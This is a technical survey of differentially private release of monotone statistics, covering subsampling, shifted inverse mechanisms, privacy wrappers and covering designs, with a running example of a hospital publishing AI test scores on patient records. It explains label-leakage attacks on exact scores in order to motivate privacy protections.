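# Differentially private release of monotone statistics by subsampling, and its use for scoring AI systems on sensitive held-out data

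## What a published score can reveal, and what differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any single record in the data behind it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006, and NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used it. The usual way to achieve it is to add enough random noise to a statistic to hide the largest change that one record could make, but for many statistics nobody can calculate that change. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (Brown, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for a broad family of statistics, those that never decrease when a record is added to the data. The method evaluates the statistic on many random subsamples and releases one of the low results. One possible use is testing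 AI systems, where the test records are often confidential and the public has an interest in the score.

### How exact scores leak

Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on the records of 2,000 patients. For each record, the system answers whether the patient has sepsis, and it passes if its answer matches the diagnosis doctors later confirmed. It passes on 1,640 records, so the hospital publishes a pass rate of 82.00%. A month later, one patient withdraws consent, and the hospital drops the record and publishes the new rate. If the system had failed on that record, the new rate is 1,640 out of 1,999, or 82.04%. If it had passed, the new rate is 1,639 out of 1,999, or 81.99%. Anyone who knows which patient withdrew can compare the published rates and tell whether the system passed on that patient's record. Someone who also knows the system's answer can work out the diagnosis. For example,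 if the system answered "no sepsis" and failed, the patient had sepsis.

This is a differencing attack. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, illustrate it with two questions to a medical database: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Both questions are about large groups, but the difference between the answers shows whether X has the trait. The data holder could try to refuse dangerous combinations of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information, and if the permitted questions are complex enough, there may be no algorithm that recognises the dangerous pairs.

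Rounding protects the patient only if the hospital's two possible second scores happen to round to the same number. To one decimal place, both are 82.0%, so the patient's result stays hidden. If the system had passed on 1,641 records, however, the first score would have been 82.05%, which rounds up to 82.1%, and a second score of 82.0% could only mean that the removed record was a pass.

For some scores, an attacker can recover labels from a single release. Log-loss, a common score for systems that output probabilities, averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to each true answer. The attack in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) recovers the true labels of any number of test records from one exact log-loss score. The attacker submits made-up predictions in which each record's odds are a different prime number, then calculates from the score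 the product of the primes for the positive records. Because a whole number has only one prime factorisation, this product identifies those records. For 2,000 records the score would need about 600 digits, so recovering every label from one score is a theoretical worry. With ten digits an attacker could still recover up to about 33 labels at a time, and sixty-odd submissions would cover the hospital's whole test set.

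The area under the ROC curve, or AUC (the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), leaks less directly. It narrows down the labels that the test set could have, and *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* (2017) shows that the number of possible labelings can even shrink as the test set grows, up to a point. A large test set therefore doesn't protect the labels by itself. A little noise doesn't either, because the attacks in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) also succeed against noisy scores. The amount of noise has to be based on a definition of what it is meant to hide.

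### The definition

A record is the unit of data that privacy protects, here one patient's entry in the test set. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record, which can mean two things. In Dwork and Roth's definition, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks (addition or removal). In Brown and colleagues' definition, the datasets are the same size and one record has a different value (replacement). Replacing a record is the same as removing one and adding another, so a guarantee under addition and removal also holds under replacement, with its main parameter, ε, doubled. A guarantee under replacement may not hold under addition and removal, because it need not hide the number of records. This doesn't matter for the hospital, which announces that its test set has 2,000 records.

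Now let M be a mechanism, meaning a procedure that takes in a dataset, makes some random choices and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0 this is pure differential privacy, and one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 1.1 for ε = 0.1. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's own random choices. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unlikely or badly collected, so the guarantee requires no assumption about where the records came from.

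A differentially private procedure must use randomness unless it returns the same answer for every dataset. If a deterministic procedure gives different answers on two datasets, then changing the first into the second, one record at a time, must change the answer at some step. The neighbouring datasets before and after that step produce different outputs, so someone who knows every record except the changed one can tell from the output which dataset is real.

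The δ allows for rare failures, and it must be much smaller than one over the number of records, because a mechanism that picks one of the 2,000 patients at random and publishes the complete record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/2,000. A value such as one in a million is more sensible. People often read δ as the probability that the e^ε bound fails, but *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is not quite right. The reading becomes correct if both numbers are adjusted slightly. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proves a conversion under which a mechanism with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million stays within the bound for ε = 1.1 except with probability at most about 14 in a million.

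What does ε = 1 mean for a person in the data? Imagine the best-informed snoop possible, who has every record except one and wants to know whether that last record is present. Before the release the snoop believes that it is with probability p. By Bayes' rule the release multiplies the odds by the ratio of two probabilities, that of the output with the record and that of the output without it, and pure differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. As Kazan and colleagues show, the belief afterwards therefore lies between

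p / (p + (1 − p)e^ε) and p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

For p = 50% and ε = 1 that is between 27% and 73%. The upper limit grows quickly with ε:

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 10% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 99.3% |

Kazan and colleagues also work out the largest shift in a snoop's belief from any starting point, (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). For ε = 1 this is 24.5 percentage points, reached when the snoop starts at about 38%. In the log-odds form used in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), the snoop's log-odds rise by at most ε. Sørensen and colleagues derive the matching bound for replacement, where the snoop knows how many records there are and wonders whose the last one is. The same limits apply to a snoop who knows less.

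Differential privacy promises to limit only the effect of taking part. If the hospital's results show that the system often misses sepsis in patients over eighty, people will draw conclusions about an eighty-five-year-old who was never in the data, and differential privacy does not prevent this. Dwork and Roth make the same point with a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may raise a smoker's premium because of the study, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker had enrolled.

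### Rules for combining private releases

Later proofs rely heavily on three consequences of the definition. The first, post-processing, is that if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is g(M(x)) for any function g that does not use the data again. This holds because g(M(x)) lands in a set S exactly when M(x) lands in the set of outputs that g sends to S, and the definition already covers that set. The hospital can therefore round a private score or turn it into a grade without weakening the protection, and nobody can undo the protection by analyzing the result alone.

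Simple composition covers several releases from the same data. If M₁ is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and M₂ is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, publishing both outputs is

(ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private.

When both δs are zero and the two mechanisms draw their randomness independently, the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. One record changes the first factor by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, hence the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This is why people speak of a privacy budget, a total ε and δ that all releases from one dataset may spend together. (Advanced composition, a sharper rule, gives a smaller total for long series of releases.)

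Group privacy answers a different question, namely what happens when two datasets differ in k records. One can walk from the first to the second through k pairs of neighbours. Each step multiplies the probability by at most e^ε and adds at most δ, and adding up the steps gives the form that Brown and colleagues use:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · (Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ/ε).

If one patient contributed five scans and the hospital treats each scan as a record, then ε = 1 per scan allows the patient's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e⁵, about 148. A hospital that wants to protect patients should treat all of a patient's scans as one record. Dwork and Roth therefore advise readers to check what counts as a single entry in any claim of differential privacy.

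### Noise that matches the sensitivity

The global sensitivity of a function f, written Δ, is the most that f can change between any two neighbouring datasets:

Δ = max |f(x) − f(y)| over all neighbours x and y.

For a count, the sensitivity Δ is 1 under either version of neighbours. The Laplace mechanism releases f(x) + Y, where Y is noise from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε. This distribution is symmetric and sharply peaked, with density (1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b). If x and y are neighbours, moving the centre from f(x) to f(y) changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(|f(x) − f(y)|/b). Since |f(x) − f(y)| is at most Δ, that factor is at most e^ε, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private. Large errors are rare, because the absolute value of the noise exceeds t times its scale with probability e^−t. Brown and colleagues sometimes truncate the noise at ±(Δ/ε) · ln(1/δ),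 which puts a hard limit on the error but adds a δ to the guarantee.

A second AI system checks prescriptions, and the hospital wants to publish the number of the 2,000 records on which it missed a dangerous drug interaction. The true count is 37. The hospital chooses ε = 1, so the noise has scale 1. Its computer draws noise of −1.3, which gives 35.7, and the hospital rounds this to 36 and publishes it. It can also publish the scale of the noise, since the privacy guarantee does not depend on keeping the method secret. Readers then know that the noise is within 3 of zero in 95% of such releases, so the published count is accurate enough for most purposes.

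A snoop who has the other 1,999 records knows that the true count is 36 or 37, depending on whether the system missed an interaction for the last patient. The hospital publishes "36" with probability 39% if the true count is 36 and 19% if it is 37. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2, below the permitted maximum of 2.7. After seeing the published "36", a snoop who began at fifty-fifty is 67% confident that there was no miss, although there was one.

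The noise also weakens the differencing attack. If this patient leaves and the hospital publishes a fresh noisy count, the difference between the two counts carries noise with a standard deviation of 2, while the patient's contribution is at most 1. The second release adds no privacy loss for the departed patient, since it doesn't use that record. For the 1,999 who stay, the two releases together give a guarantee of ε = 2. Dwork and Roth caution that careless floating-point arithmetic can destroy the guarantee, because rounding may leave some outputs possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour.

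Noise is no use when the answer is a choice from a list, or when a slightly wrong number is worthless. For such cases there is the exponential mechanism. It gives every candidate answer r a score u(x, r), higher for better answers, and picks r with probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(x, r) / (2Δ)),

where Δ is now the most that one record can change the score of any candidate. One record changes each candidate's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). It changes the sum of all weights, by which the mechanism divides, by at most the same factor, and together they make e^ε. The list of candidates must not depend on the data. With |R| candidates, the chosen one falls short of the best score by more than (2Δ/ε)(ln |R| + t) with probability at most e^−t. Say the hospital wants to name the most frequent of ten kinds of error, scoring each kind by its count. At ε = 1 the kind it names will, with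 probability of at least 95%, have a count within 11 of the highest.

### Quantiles, and a statistic with no useful bound

Two notions from elementary statistics remain. The cumulative distribution function F of a random quantity gives, for each value ℓ, the probability that the quantity is at most ℓ. The v-quantile reads the same curve in the other direction:

Q(v) = the smallest ℓ with F(ℓ) ≥ v.

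Suppose that a sepsis system raised its alarm after 3, 5, 5, 8 and 9 minutes for five patients, and we pick one of these delays at random. Then F(5) = 3/5, because three of the five delays are 5 minutes or less. The 0.2-quantile is 3, the 0.5-quantile (the median) is 5 and the 0.8-quantile is 8. The definition implies that Q(v) ≤ ℓ exactly when F(ℓ) ≥ v, so any statement about probabilities can be rewritten as one about quantiles.

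A hospital might reasonably want to publish its median delay, but the Laplace mechanism cannot handle the median. No single change to the five delays above could move their median below 5 or above 8, but global sensitivity covers all possible datasets, including one where three patients waited 0 minutes and two waited a million. Changing one of those zeros to a million moves the median from 0 to a million. Larger values would move it further, without limit, so the global sensitivity of the median is infinite, as Steinke (2023) notes in *Beyond Global Sensitivity via Inverse Sensitivity*. If the hospital capped all delays at 24 hours, the sensitivity would be 1,440 minutes, and at ε = 1 the noise added to a median of about five minutes would typically run to hours.

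With the median, one can at least see what goes wrong, but Brown and colleagues consider harder cases, such as a single coefficient in a regression with many variables. The analyst may have little more than a program that takes in data and returns a number. Running the program shows its value only on the datasets one tries, while global sensitivity depends on every possible dataset. The data holder then needs a way to release the number privately and still accurately when nobody can give a useful bound on how much one record might change it.

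## Earlier ways to release a statistic whose sensitivity is unknown

When the global sensitivity is infinite, an obvious alternative is the local sensitivity of the function f at the dataset x, which is the most that f can change between x and any neighbour of x. For the median of the five alarm delays, it is 3 minutes, the distance from 5 to 8. In a large dataset, the values next to the median usually lie very close to it, so the local sensitivity is often near zero. However, adding Laplace noise with scale equal to the local sensitivity divided by ε does not guarantee differential privacy.

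This isn't private, because the amount of noise now depends on the records. Suppose the hospital enters 1,440 minutes whenever the alarm did not sound within a day. In one dataset, four patients have delays of 5 minutes and one has 1,440. Changing any one record leaves the median at 5, so the local sensitivity is 0, the hospital adds no noise, and it publishes exactly 5. If one of the 5s is changed to 1,440, the median is still 5, but one more such change would raise it to 1,440, so the local sensitivity is now 1,435 minutes. At ε = 1 the hospital adds noise of that scale and might publish 812. The output "exactly 5" has probability 1 on the first dataset and probability 0 on its neighbour, which violates the definition of differential privacy for every ε and every δ below 1. Keeping the scale of the noise secret would not help, because the published number can reveal it.

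In 2007, Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith proposed scaling the noise to smooth sensitivity, an upper bound on the local sensitivity that changes by only a small factor between neighbouring datasets. The amount of noise therefore reveals little about the data. In 2009, Dwork and Lei introduced propose-test-release, in which the data holder guesses a bound on the local sensitivity, privately measures how many records would have to change to make the guess wrong, and releases the statistic only if that number is large.

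Steinke and Steinke (2025) point out in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* that both methods require knowledge of f on datasets that nobody has. One can work this out by hand for the median, but for a black box, meaning a program that one can run but not analyse, it could take exponentially or even infinitely many runs. The local sensitivity may also be infinite, in which case every upper bound on it is infinite too. For example, adding one large enough value to a dataset can move its mean arbitrarily far.

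### Subsample-and-aggregate

The same 2007 paper describes subsample-and-aggregate, a method that avoids these difficulties. The data holder splits the records into k disjoint blocks without looking at their contents and runs the program on each block. A standard private method then takes the k results as its dataset and releases a typical value. Each record is in only one block, so it can change only one of the k results. That result may change by any amount, but the privacy proof concerns only the last step, where a single odd result has little effect.

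The simplest version ends by averaging the block results. *Differentially Private Methods for Releasing Results of Stability Analyses* (2021) shows that if f has global sensitivity Δ, its average over k blocks has sensitivity Δ/k. With 40 blocks and delays capped at 1,440 minutes, the average of the block medians has a sensitivity of 36 minutes. This is much lower than 1,440, but still too high when the median is five minutes.

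A vote needs no bound on f at all. Suppose the hospital fits a regression with many variables and wants to publish only whether, other things being equal, the alarm comes later for older patients. Each block gives a yes or a no. One record can change the number of yes votes by at most 1, so the hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to that number, truncated at ±(1/ε) · ln(1/δ), and publishes "yes" if the result exceeds k/2. If all blocks agree, the true count is 0 or k, and the published answer is certain to be right as long as

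k > (2/ε) · ln(1/δ).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this splits the hospital's 2,000 records into 28 blocks of about 71 each. For ε = 0.1, it gives 277 blocks of about seven.

A cleverer way of counting votes could save a constant factor but not much more. Suppose that one altered record in a block can flip that block's answer. Then k altered records can turn a unanimous no into a unanimous yes. If the published answer is wrong with probability at most β in either case, group privacy requires

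1 − β ≤ e^(kε) · (β + δ/ε), and hence k ≥ (1/ε) · ln((1 − β)/(β + δ/ε)).

With ε = 1 and both β and δ at one in a million, k must be at least 14. So when the program needs n₀ records for a good answer, subsample-and-aggregate needs roughly (1/ε) · log(1/δ) times n₀. (If occasional wrong answers are acceptable, the logarithm shrinks, but the factor 1/ε stays.)

Some programs fail when they lose this much data. A regression with 100 coefficients has no unique solution on 71 records. Steinke and Steinke give a more extreme example, in which each record consists of d random bits and one more bit, which records whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. With slightly more than d records, one can almost always find the hidden positions. With d − 10 records, the chance of determining whether the first position is among them is at most 1 in 1,024, so a block of that size would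 almost always cast its vote by guessing at random. Other statistics can be computed on a small block but mean something different there. The longest delay among 71 patients is usually shorter than the longest among 2,000, and averaging over the blocks does not correct this.

### Counting only removals

The maximum is also a hard case for local sensitivity, since one new record can raise it without limit. Removing a record is another matter, because the maximum can then fall only to the second-largest value. This asymmetry is the starting point of *Beyond Local Sensitivity via Down Sensitivity* (Steinke, 2023). The down sensitivity of f at x, for k removals, is

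DS_k(x) = max |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ that one gets by removing at most k records from x.

For the maximum of the delays 3, 5, 5, 8 and 9 minutes, the down sensitivity is 1 minute for one removal, 4 minutes for two or three, and 6 minutes for four. The definition involves only records in the dataset, so a data holder can compute down sensitivity with a finite number of runs, and the program never has to process an invented record that might make it crash or return nonsense. Down sensitivity is never larger than local sensitivity for the same number of additions and removals, and it can be far smaller.

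Down sensitivity does not by itself give a private method, since noise scaled to it would leak information just as noise scaled to local sensitivity does. For some functions, it can also jump when a single record is added. Take n records that all equal 1, and let f be the sum. Removing k records lowers the sum by k, so the down sensitivity for one removal is 1. If we add a record with the value −100n, the down sensitivity for one removal rises to 100n, because removing the new record raises the sum by that much. Jumps of this form cannot happen when f is monotone, meaning that f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever x′ is a subset of x. The maximum is monotone, and so is a sum of nonnegative values.

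### The shifted inverse mechanism

*Shifted Inverse* (Fang, Dong and Yi, 2022) gives a private method for releasing monotone functions, with error that depends on down sensitivity. The method was intended for datasets to which one person can contribute any number of items. When privacy must cover everything a person contributed, even the total number of items has a very large global sensitivity.

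Instead of adding noise to f(x), the method gives every possible answer y a loss:

ℓ(x, y) = the smallest number of records that one must remove from x so that f of the remaining records is at most y.

For the maximum of the five delays, in whole minutes, and with the maximum of an empty dataset set to 0, the losses are:

| Candidate answer y | 9 or more | 8 | 5 to 7 | 3 or 4 | 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
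| Records to remove | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A record can change the maximum by any amount, but each of these losses by at most 1. This bound on the losses holds for every monotone function, and the proof uses two lemmas. Let y be a candidate that is at least the value of f on the empty dataset, and let x′ be a subset of x.

**Lemma 1 (the only step that needs monotonicity).** ℓ(x′, y) ≤ ℓ(x, y).

Let R be a smallest set of records whose removal from x brings f down to y or below. We remove from x′ the records of R that it contains. What remains of x′ is a subset of what remains of x, so f is at most y on it because f is monotone. We removed at most |R| records.

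**Lemma 2.** ℓ(x, y) ≤ ℓ(x′, y) + the number of records in x but not in x′.

Removing from x the records that are missing from x′ leaves x′, and by definition another ℓ(x′, y) removals bring f down to y or below.

Together the lemmas show that adding a record either leaves the loss unchanged or raises it by 1. Replacing a record also changes the loss by at most 1. Suppose x and z differ in the value of one record, and let w contain the records they share. Then ℓ(x, y) ≤ ℓ(w, y) + 1 by Lemma 2 and ℓ(w, y) ≤ ℓ(z, y) by Lemma 1, so ℓ(x, y) ≤ ℓ(z, y) + 1. Exchanging x and z gives the reverse bound. The loss therefore has global sensitivity 1 under either definition of neighbours, whatever the sensitivity of f.

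The sum with the large negative record shows how the argument fails without monotonicity. With that record present, the sum is below 0, so ℓ(x, 0) = 0. Without it, n ones remain, and all of them must be removed before the sum is 0. Removing one record therefore raises the loss from 0 to n, which Lemma 1 rules out for monotone functions. Anyone who ran the mechanism on this function would publish a number with no privacy guarantee and could not tell this from the output.

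### Why it aims too low on purpose

The loss has sensitivity 1, so the exponential mechanism can use it, with low loss counting as a high score. But the mechanism would mostly return values that are far too high, because the loss is 0 at the true value f(x) and at every y above it. On the five delays, for example, 9 minutes and 1,440 minutes have the same loss.

Fang and colleagues therefore shift the target loss to a whole number τ above 0, so that the mechanism prefers answers whose loss is close to τ. For the maximum, the target is the (τ + 1)-th largest value. If the loss of the chosen answer differs from τ by less than τ, it lies strictly between 0 and 2τ. The answer is then below f(x), but removing fewer than 2τ records would bring f down to the answer or lower, so the answer can be far too low only if f is sensitive to those removals.

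Ties require a correction. If all 2,000 delays are 5 minutes, the loss of the maximum is 0 for every y from 5 upwards and 2,000 for every y below 5, so no answer has a loss near τ. The correction uses a second count, ℓ̄(x, y), which is the number of removals needed to bring f strictly below y. The mechanism then rates each answer by the larger of ℓ − τ and τ − ℓ̄, and is more likely to release an answer with a lower rating. For y = 5 both differences are negative, so 5 has by far the lowest rating. The same proof shows that the second count has sensitivity 1.

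The candidate answers must form a finite list Y, fixed in advance. Setting

τ = (2/ε) · ln(|Y|/β), rounded up,

gives an ε-differentially private answer M(x) that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − β,

f(x) − DS_2τ(x) ≤ M(x) ≤ f(x).

Suppose the hospital wants the longest delay among its 2,000 patients, in whole minutes from 0 to 1,440. With ε = 1 and β = 5%, τ is 21, and the published number has at least a 95% chance of lying between the longest delay and the 43rd longest. This is a useful answer if the longest delays decrease gradually, but if three alarms took hours and all the others took less than an hour, the published number will probably be less than an hour.

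Some underestimation is inevitable when one new record can raise f without limit. A private method has to give similar answers with and without such a record, so it cannot provide an upper bound that holds for every dataset. For a safety statistic such as the longest delay, underestimation makes things look safer than they are.

The exponential mechanism makes no use of the fact that the loss falls steadily as y rises. A noisy binary search does. It compares the loss of the middle candidate, plus noise, with τ, discards half of the candidates, and repeats. *Beyond Local Sensitivity via Down Sensitivity* shows that τ then grows more slowly with the length of the list, provided one adds up the privacy cost of the steps by a sharper rule than simple composition. With simple composition, τ would be about 56 in the hospital's example, worse than 21. If δ may be above 0, more elaborate algorithms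 bring τ down to about

(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · 2^O(log*|Y|),

where log* is the number of times one must take a logarithm before the result drops to 1 or below. It is at most 5 for any number of up to 19,000 digits. Steinke and Steinke remark, however, that these algorithms are complicated and that, to their knowledge, nobody has ever implemented them.

### The price in computing time

The losses are easy to find for the maximum, by sorting the records and counting from the top. There is no such shortcut for an unknown monotone program, so checking whether 42 removals can bring f below y may require trying all of the about 10^87 ways to remove 42 records from 2,000. In general, Fang and colleagues give a running time equal to the size of the dataset raised to a power of order (1/ε) · log D, where D is the largest possible output.

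They used the structure of several common functions to find polynomial-time versions of the general mechanism. These functions are sums and counts, the k-th largest value, the number of distinct values, the frequency of the most common value, and frequency moments (the count of each value, raised to a fixed power and summed over all values). Some of these versions are approximations.

The general mechanism is also provably near-optimal, a guarantee that the fast versions for distinct values and for the highest frequency lack. Roughly, its error on x exceeds that of the best private method designed for x and for the datasets obtained from x by a few removals by at most a factor of order (1/ε) · log D. However, the approach has no way to handle a monotone function that nobody has studied, such as the output of a long program, in a reasonable time.

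### Wrappers for arbitrary functions

If an outside analyst sends the hospital a program and promises that it is monotone, the patients' privacy depends on that promise. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) studies methods, called privacy wrappers, that stay private whatever the program does. A wrapper runs the program on the dataset and on subsets of it, and releases a single private number. The analyst must state the range of possible outputs, but privacy does not depend on that range being correct, because the wrapper can replace any output outside it. The wrapper can also stop a program that runs too long.

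Their main wrapper, Sens-o-Matic, first turns the program's function into a monotone one and then applies the shifted inverse mechanism. Steinke and Steinke give a compact version of this construction. Let x have n records, and run f on every subset of x with n − t records. For any part z of the dataset, define

g(z) = the largest of those values whose subsets lie entirely within z,

or the lowest possible output if there are none. Adding a record to z can only bring more subsets into the comparison, so g is monotone for every f. As long as at most t records are missing, at least one of the subsets is intact. If t is large enough for the shifted inverse mechanism, its answer therefore lies between the smallest and the largest value that f took on the subsets.

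Each run now uses all but t records, so the loss of data is additive. Here t is of order (1/ε) · log(1/δ), apart from a slowly growing factor for the number of possible outputs. The answer's accuracy depends on how much f changes when a few records are removed. Linder and colleagues give the average as an example. Removing up to λ of n records changes it by at most λ/(n − λ) times the difference between the largest and smallest values. For 2,000 delays between 0 and 60 minutes and 40 removals, this bound is about 1.2 minutes, whereas the local sensitivity would have been infinite.

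The number of runs is of order n^t, or about n^((1/ε) · log(1/δ)). For the yes-or-no question about older patients, t = 27 would match the margin of the vote with 28 blocks. Each run would use 1,973 records instead of 71, but the method would need about 10^61 runs. Linder and colleagues also prove that no wrapper with this kind of accuracy can use substantially fewer runs.

In an older line of work, the analyst also supplies a sensitivity bound c. The wrapper must be private even if the bound is wrong, but it needs to be accurate only if the bound is correct. One such wrapper, TAHOE, adds noise that is larger than the usual c/ε by a factor of about log(1/δ)/ε. A second wrapper by Linder and colleagues reduces the noise to the order of c/ε, but it still explores removals of up to about (1/ε) · log(1/δ) records, so running time remains a problem.

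### Covering designs

Steinke and Steinke, in a paper accepted for the 2026 learning-theory conference COLT, use a tool from combinatorics to cover the wide range between 28 runs on small blocks and 10^61 runs on nearly all the data. An (n, m, t)-covering design is a collection of m-element subsets of n items such that every group of t items lies inside at least one of the subsets. The data holder leaves out one subset at a time and runs the program on the other n − m records. Whichever t records may be corrupted, at least one run uses none of them.

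The rest of the method is as before. The function g takes the largest value among the runs whose records are all still present, and the shifted inverse mechanism releases a private version of g. Subsample-and-aggregate and the exhaustive method of Linder and colleagues are the two extremes. For the hospital's yes-or-no question, with 2,000 records, ε = 1, δ = one in a million and t = 27, the choices look like this:

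| What each run uses | Records per run | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One of 28 blocks | 71 | 28 |
| Two of 29 blocks | 138 | 406 |
| Three of 30 blocks | 200 | 4,060 |
| Half of the records | 1,000 | 160 million to 20 billion |
| All but 27 records | 1,973 | about 10^61 |

The range for half of the records comes from general bounds on the size of the best covering design. If each run of the program takes one second, the pairs take seven minutes and the triples a little over an hour, while half of the records would take at least five years. The regression with 100 coefficients cannot be fitted on single blocks, but it can at least be fitted on pairs. Steinke and Steinke consider such small multiples of the block size the most practical choice.

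The use of pairs also explains why the last step is more than a simple majority vote. Suppose t = 3 and there are five blocks, A to E, which form ten pairs. The correct answer is no, but one corrupted record in block A makes the program output yes on every pair that includes A, which is four of the ten. A similar record in block B raises the count to seven, so two corrupted records would make a simple majority wrong.

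The method therefore counts the smallest number of blocks it must discard so that no remaining pair gives a yes. If each block is drawn as a point, with a line between two blocks whenever their pair gives a yes, this number is the size of a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of points that touches every line. It is 0 if every pair gives a no, 1 with one corrupted record, and 2 with two. If all ten pairs give a yes, it is 4, because any two remaining blocks would still have a line between them.

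Changing one record affects only the lines that meet at its block. Adding that block to an old cover gives a valid cover of the new drawing, so the size of the smallest cover changes by at most 1, and the hospital can release it with Laplace noise. With 29 blocks, the size is 0 if the answer is no for all 406 pairs and 28 if it is yes for all of them. Noise truncated at 13.8 is too small to make these two cases indistinguishable. If the answers are mixed, the published answer may be yes or no, but it is just as private.

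The method requires many runs, and all of them should be right at once, so their chances of error add up. If each pair is wrong with probability 1 in 10,000, all 406 pairs are right with probability at least about 96%. The actual probability should be higher, because pairs that share a block tend to be right or wrong together. This calculation also assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution, although the privacy guarantee does not.

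The other difficulty is finding the vertex cover. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every graph. A computer can solve it for 29 points, but finer designs lead to a more general version of the problem with many more points. Steinke and Steinke note that they haven't proved their method inherently slow. The data holder can choose the design, and they leave open whether one with enough structure might make the covers easy to find.

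The number of runs is harder to reduce. Steinke and Steinke prove that any method that is private for every f, and accurate whenever f is reliable on n − m records, needs roughly as many runs as a covering design has subsets. If every run includes at least one of t corrupted records, every run can be wrong, but group privacy keeps the published answer close to the answer on clean data. So for any t records that might be corrupted, some run must avoid them all. Steinke and Steinke note that Brown and colleagues have since extended this lower bound to methods that need to be private only for monotone functions, so assuming monotonicity does not remove it. Brown and colleagues' own method does assume monotonicity. It uses quantiles over random subsamples and runs in polynomial time.

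### Several numbers at once

All these methods release a single number. A hospital that wants all the coefficients of its regression could release them one by one and divide the privacy budget among them, but the results might not be consistent with one another. *Private Evaluation of High-Dimensional Functions* (Afzali, Ashtiani and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset in which half of the records are the point (0, 0) and half are the point (1, 1). The function returns a two-dimensional version of the median, and removing one record can move it to either point. A method that treats the coordinates separately may therefore return (0, 1), which is acceptable in each coordinate but far from all the data.

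Their method instead returns, with high probability, a point in the convex hull of the values that f takes when a limited number of records are removed. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all these values, which in this example is the line segment between the two points. To find such a point privately, they measure the depth of candidate points. A point's depth is the number of records one must remove before it falls outside the hull of the values that f takes on large subsets of the remaining records. Adding records can only enlarge the hull, so the hull is monotone even if f is not. The depth has sensitivity 1 by the same two-step argument as the loss ℓ. Helly's theorem, a classical result in geometry, guarantees that sufficiently deep points exist.

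The number of removals λ grows with the number of coordinates d. For pure differential privacy, λ is of order d³ · log(|Y|/β)/ε, where Y is the list of possible outputs and β is the probability of failure. If δ may be above 0, λ is about d^2.5 · log(1/(βδ))/ε, ignoring slowly growing factors. For ten coefficients, d³ alone is 1,000, so the method helps little for a hospital with 2,000 patients. With more data, it compares well with subsample-and-aggregate. If f is reliable on any h records, the method of Afzali and colleagues needs about h + λ records, while subsample-and-aggregate needs about λ · h because it uses separate blocks. For h = 5,000 and λ = 1,000, that is 6,000 records instead of five million. This saves data but not computation, because the number of subsets within λ removals still grows like n^λ.

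Ittai Rubinstein, Chris Ge and Samuel Hopkins presented a faster method for vector outputs, also at COLT 2026, and applied it to linear regression with many variables. Afzali and colleagues say that this method, called subsample-test-aggregate, runs efficiently but needs a test to go with the function. The test must certify that removing records changes the function's result only by a bounded amount, and its probability of passing must not drop too sharply when one record is removed. Each new kind of statistic therefore needs a suitable test, and an analyst who has only a program cannot use the method without first devising one.

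## Quantiles over random subsamples, and why one record moves them little

The shifted inverse mechanism rates each possible answer by how many records one must remove to lower f to that answer. For an unfamiliar f, searching for that number can take too long to be practical. Brown and colleagues avoid the search by running f on many small random subsamples and counting how often the result is low.

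### The subsampling distribution

For each record in a dataset Z, the data holder tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability p. The records with heads form a subsample S, and the data holder runs f on it. With 2,000 records and p = 0.1, a subsample has 200 records on average and almost always between 160 and 240. The subsampling distribution is the distribution of f(S) over all possible results of the coin tosses. Its cumulative distribution function is

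F(ℓ) = Pr[f(S) ≤ ℓ],

and Q_Z(v) is its v-quantile, the smallest ℓ with F(ℓ) ≥ v. The dataset is fixed here and only the coins are random, so nothing in this section depends on how the hospital chose its patients.

For the longest delay, the distribution has a simple formula. The longest delay in S is at most ℓ exactly when S misses every record with a delay above ℓ. If there are k such records, F(ℓ) = (1 − p)^k. For the five delays 3, 5, 5, 8 and 9 minutes and p = 0.2, this gives:

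| Value ℓ, in minutes | 9 or more | 8 | 5 to 7 | 3 or 4 | 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records above ℓ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| F(ℓ) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

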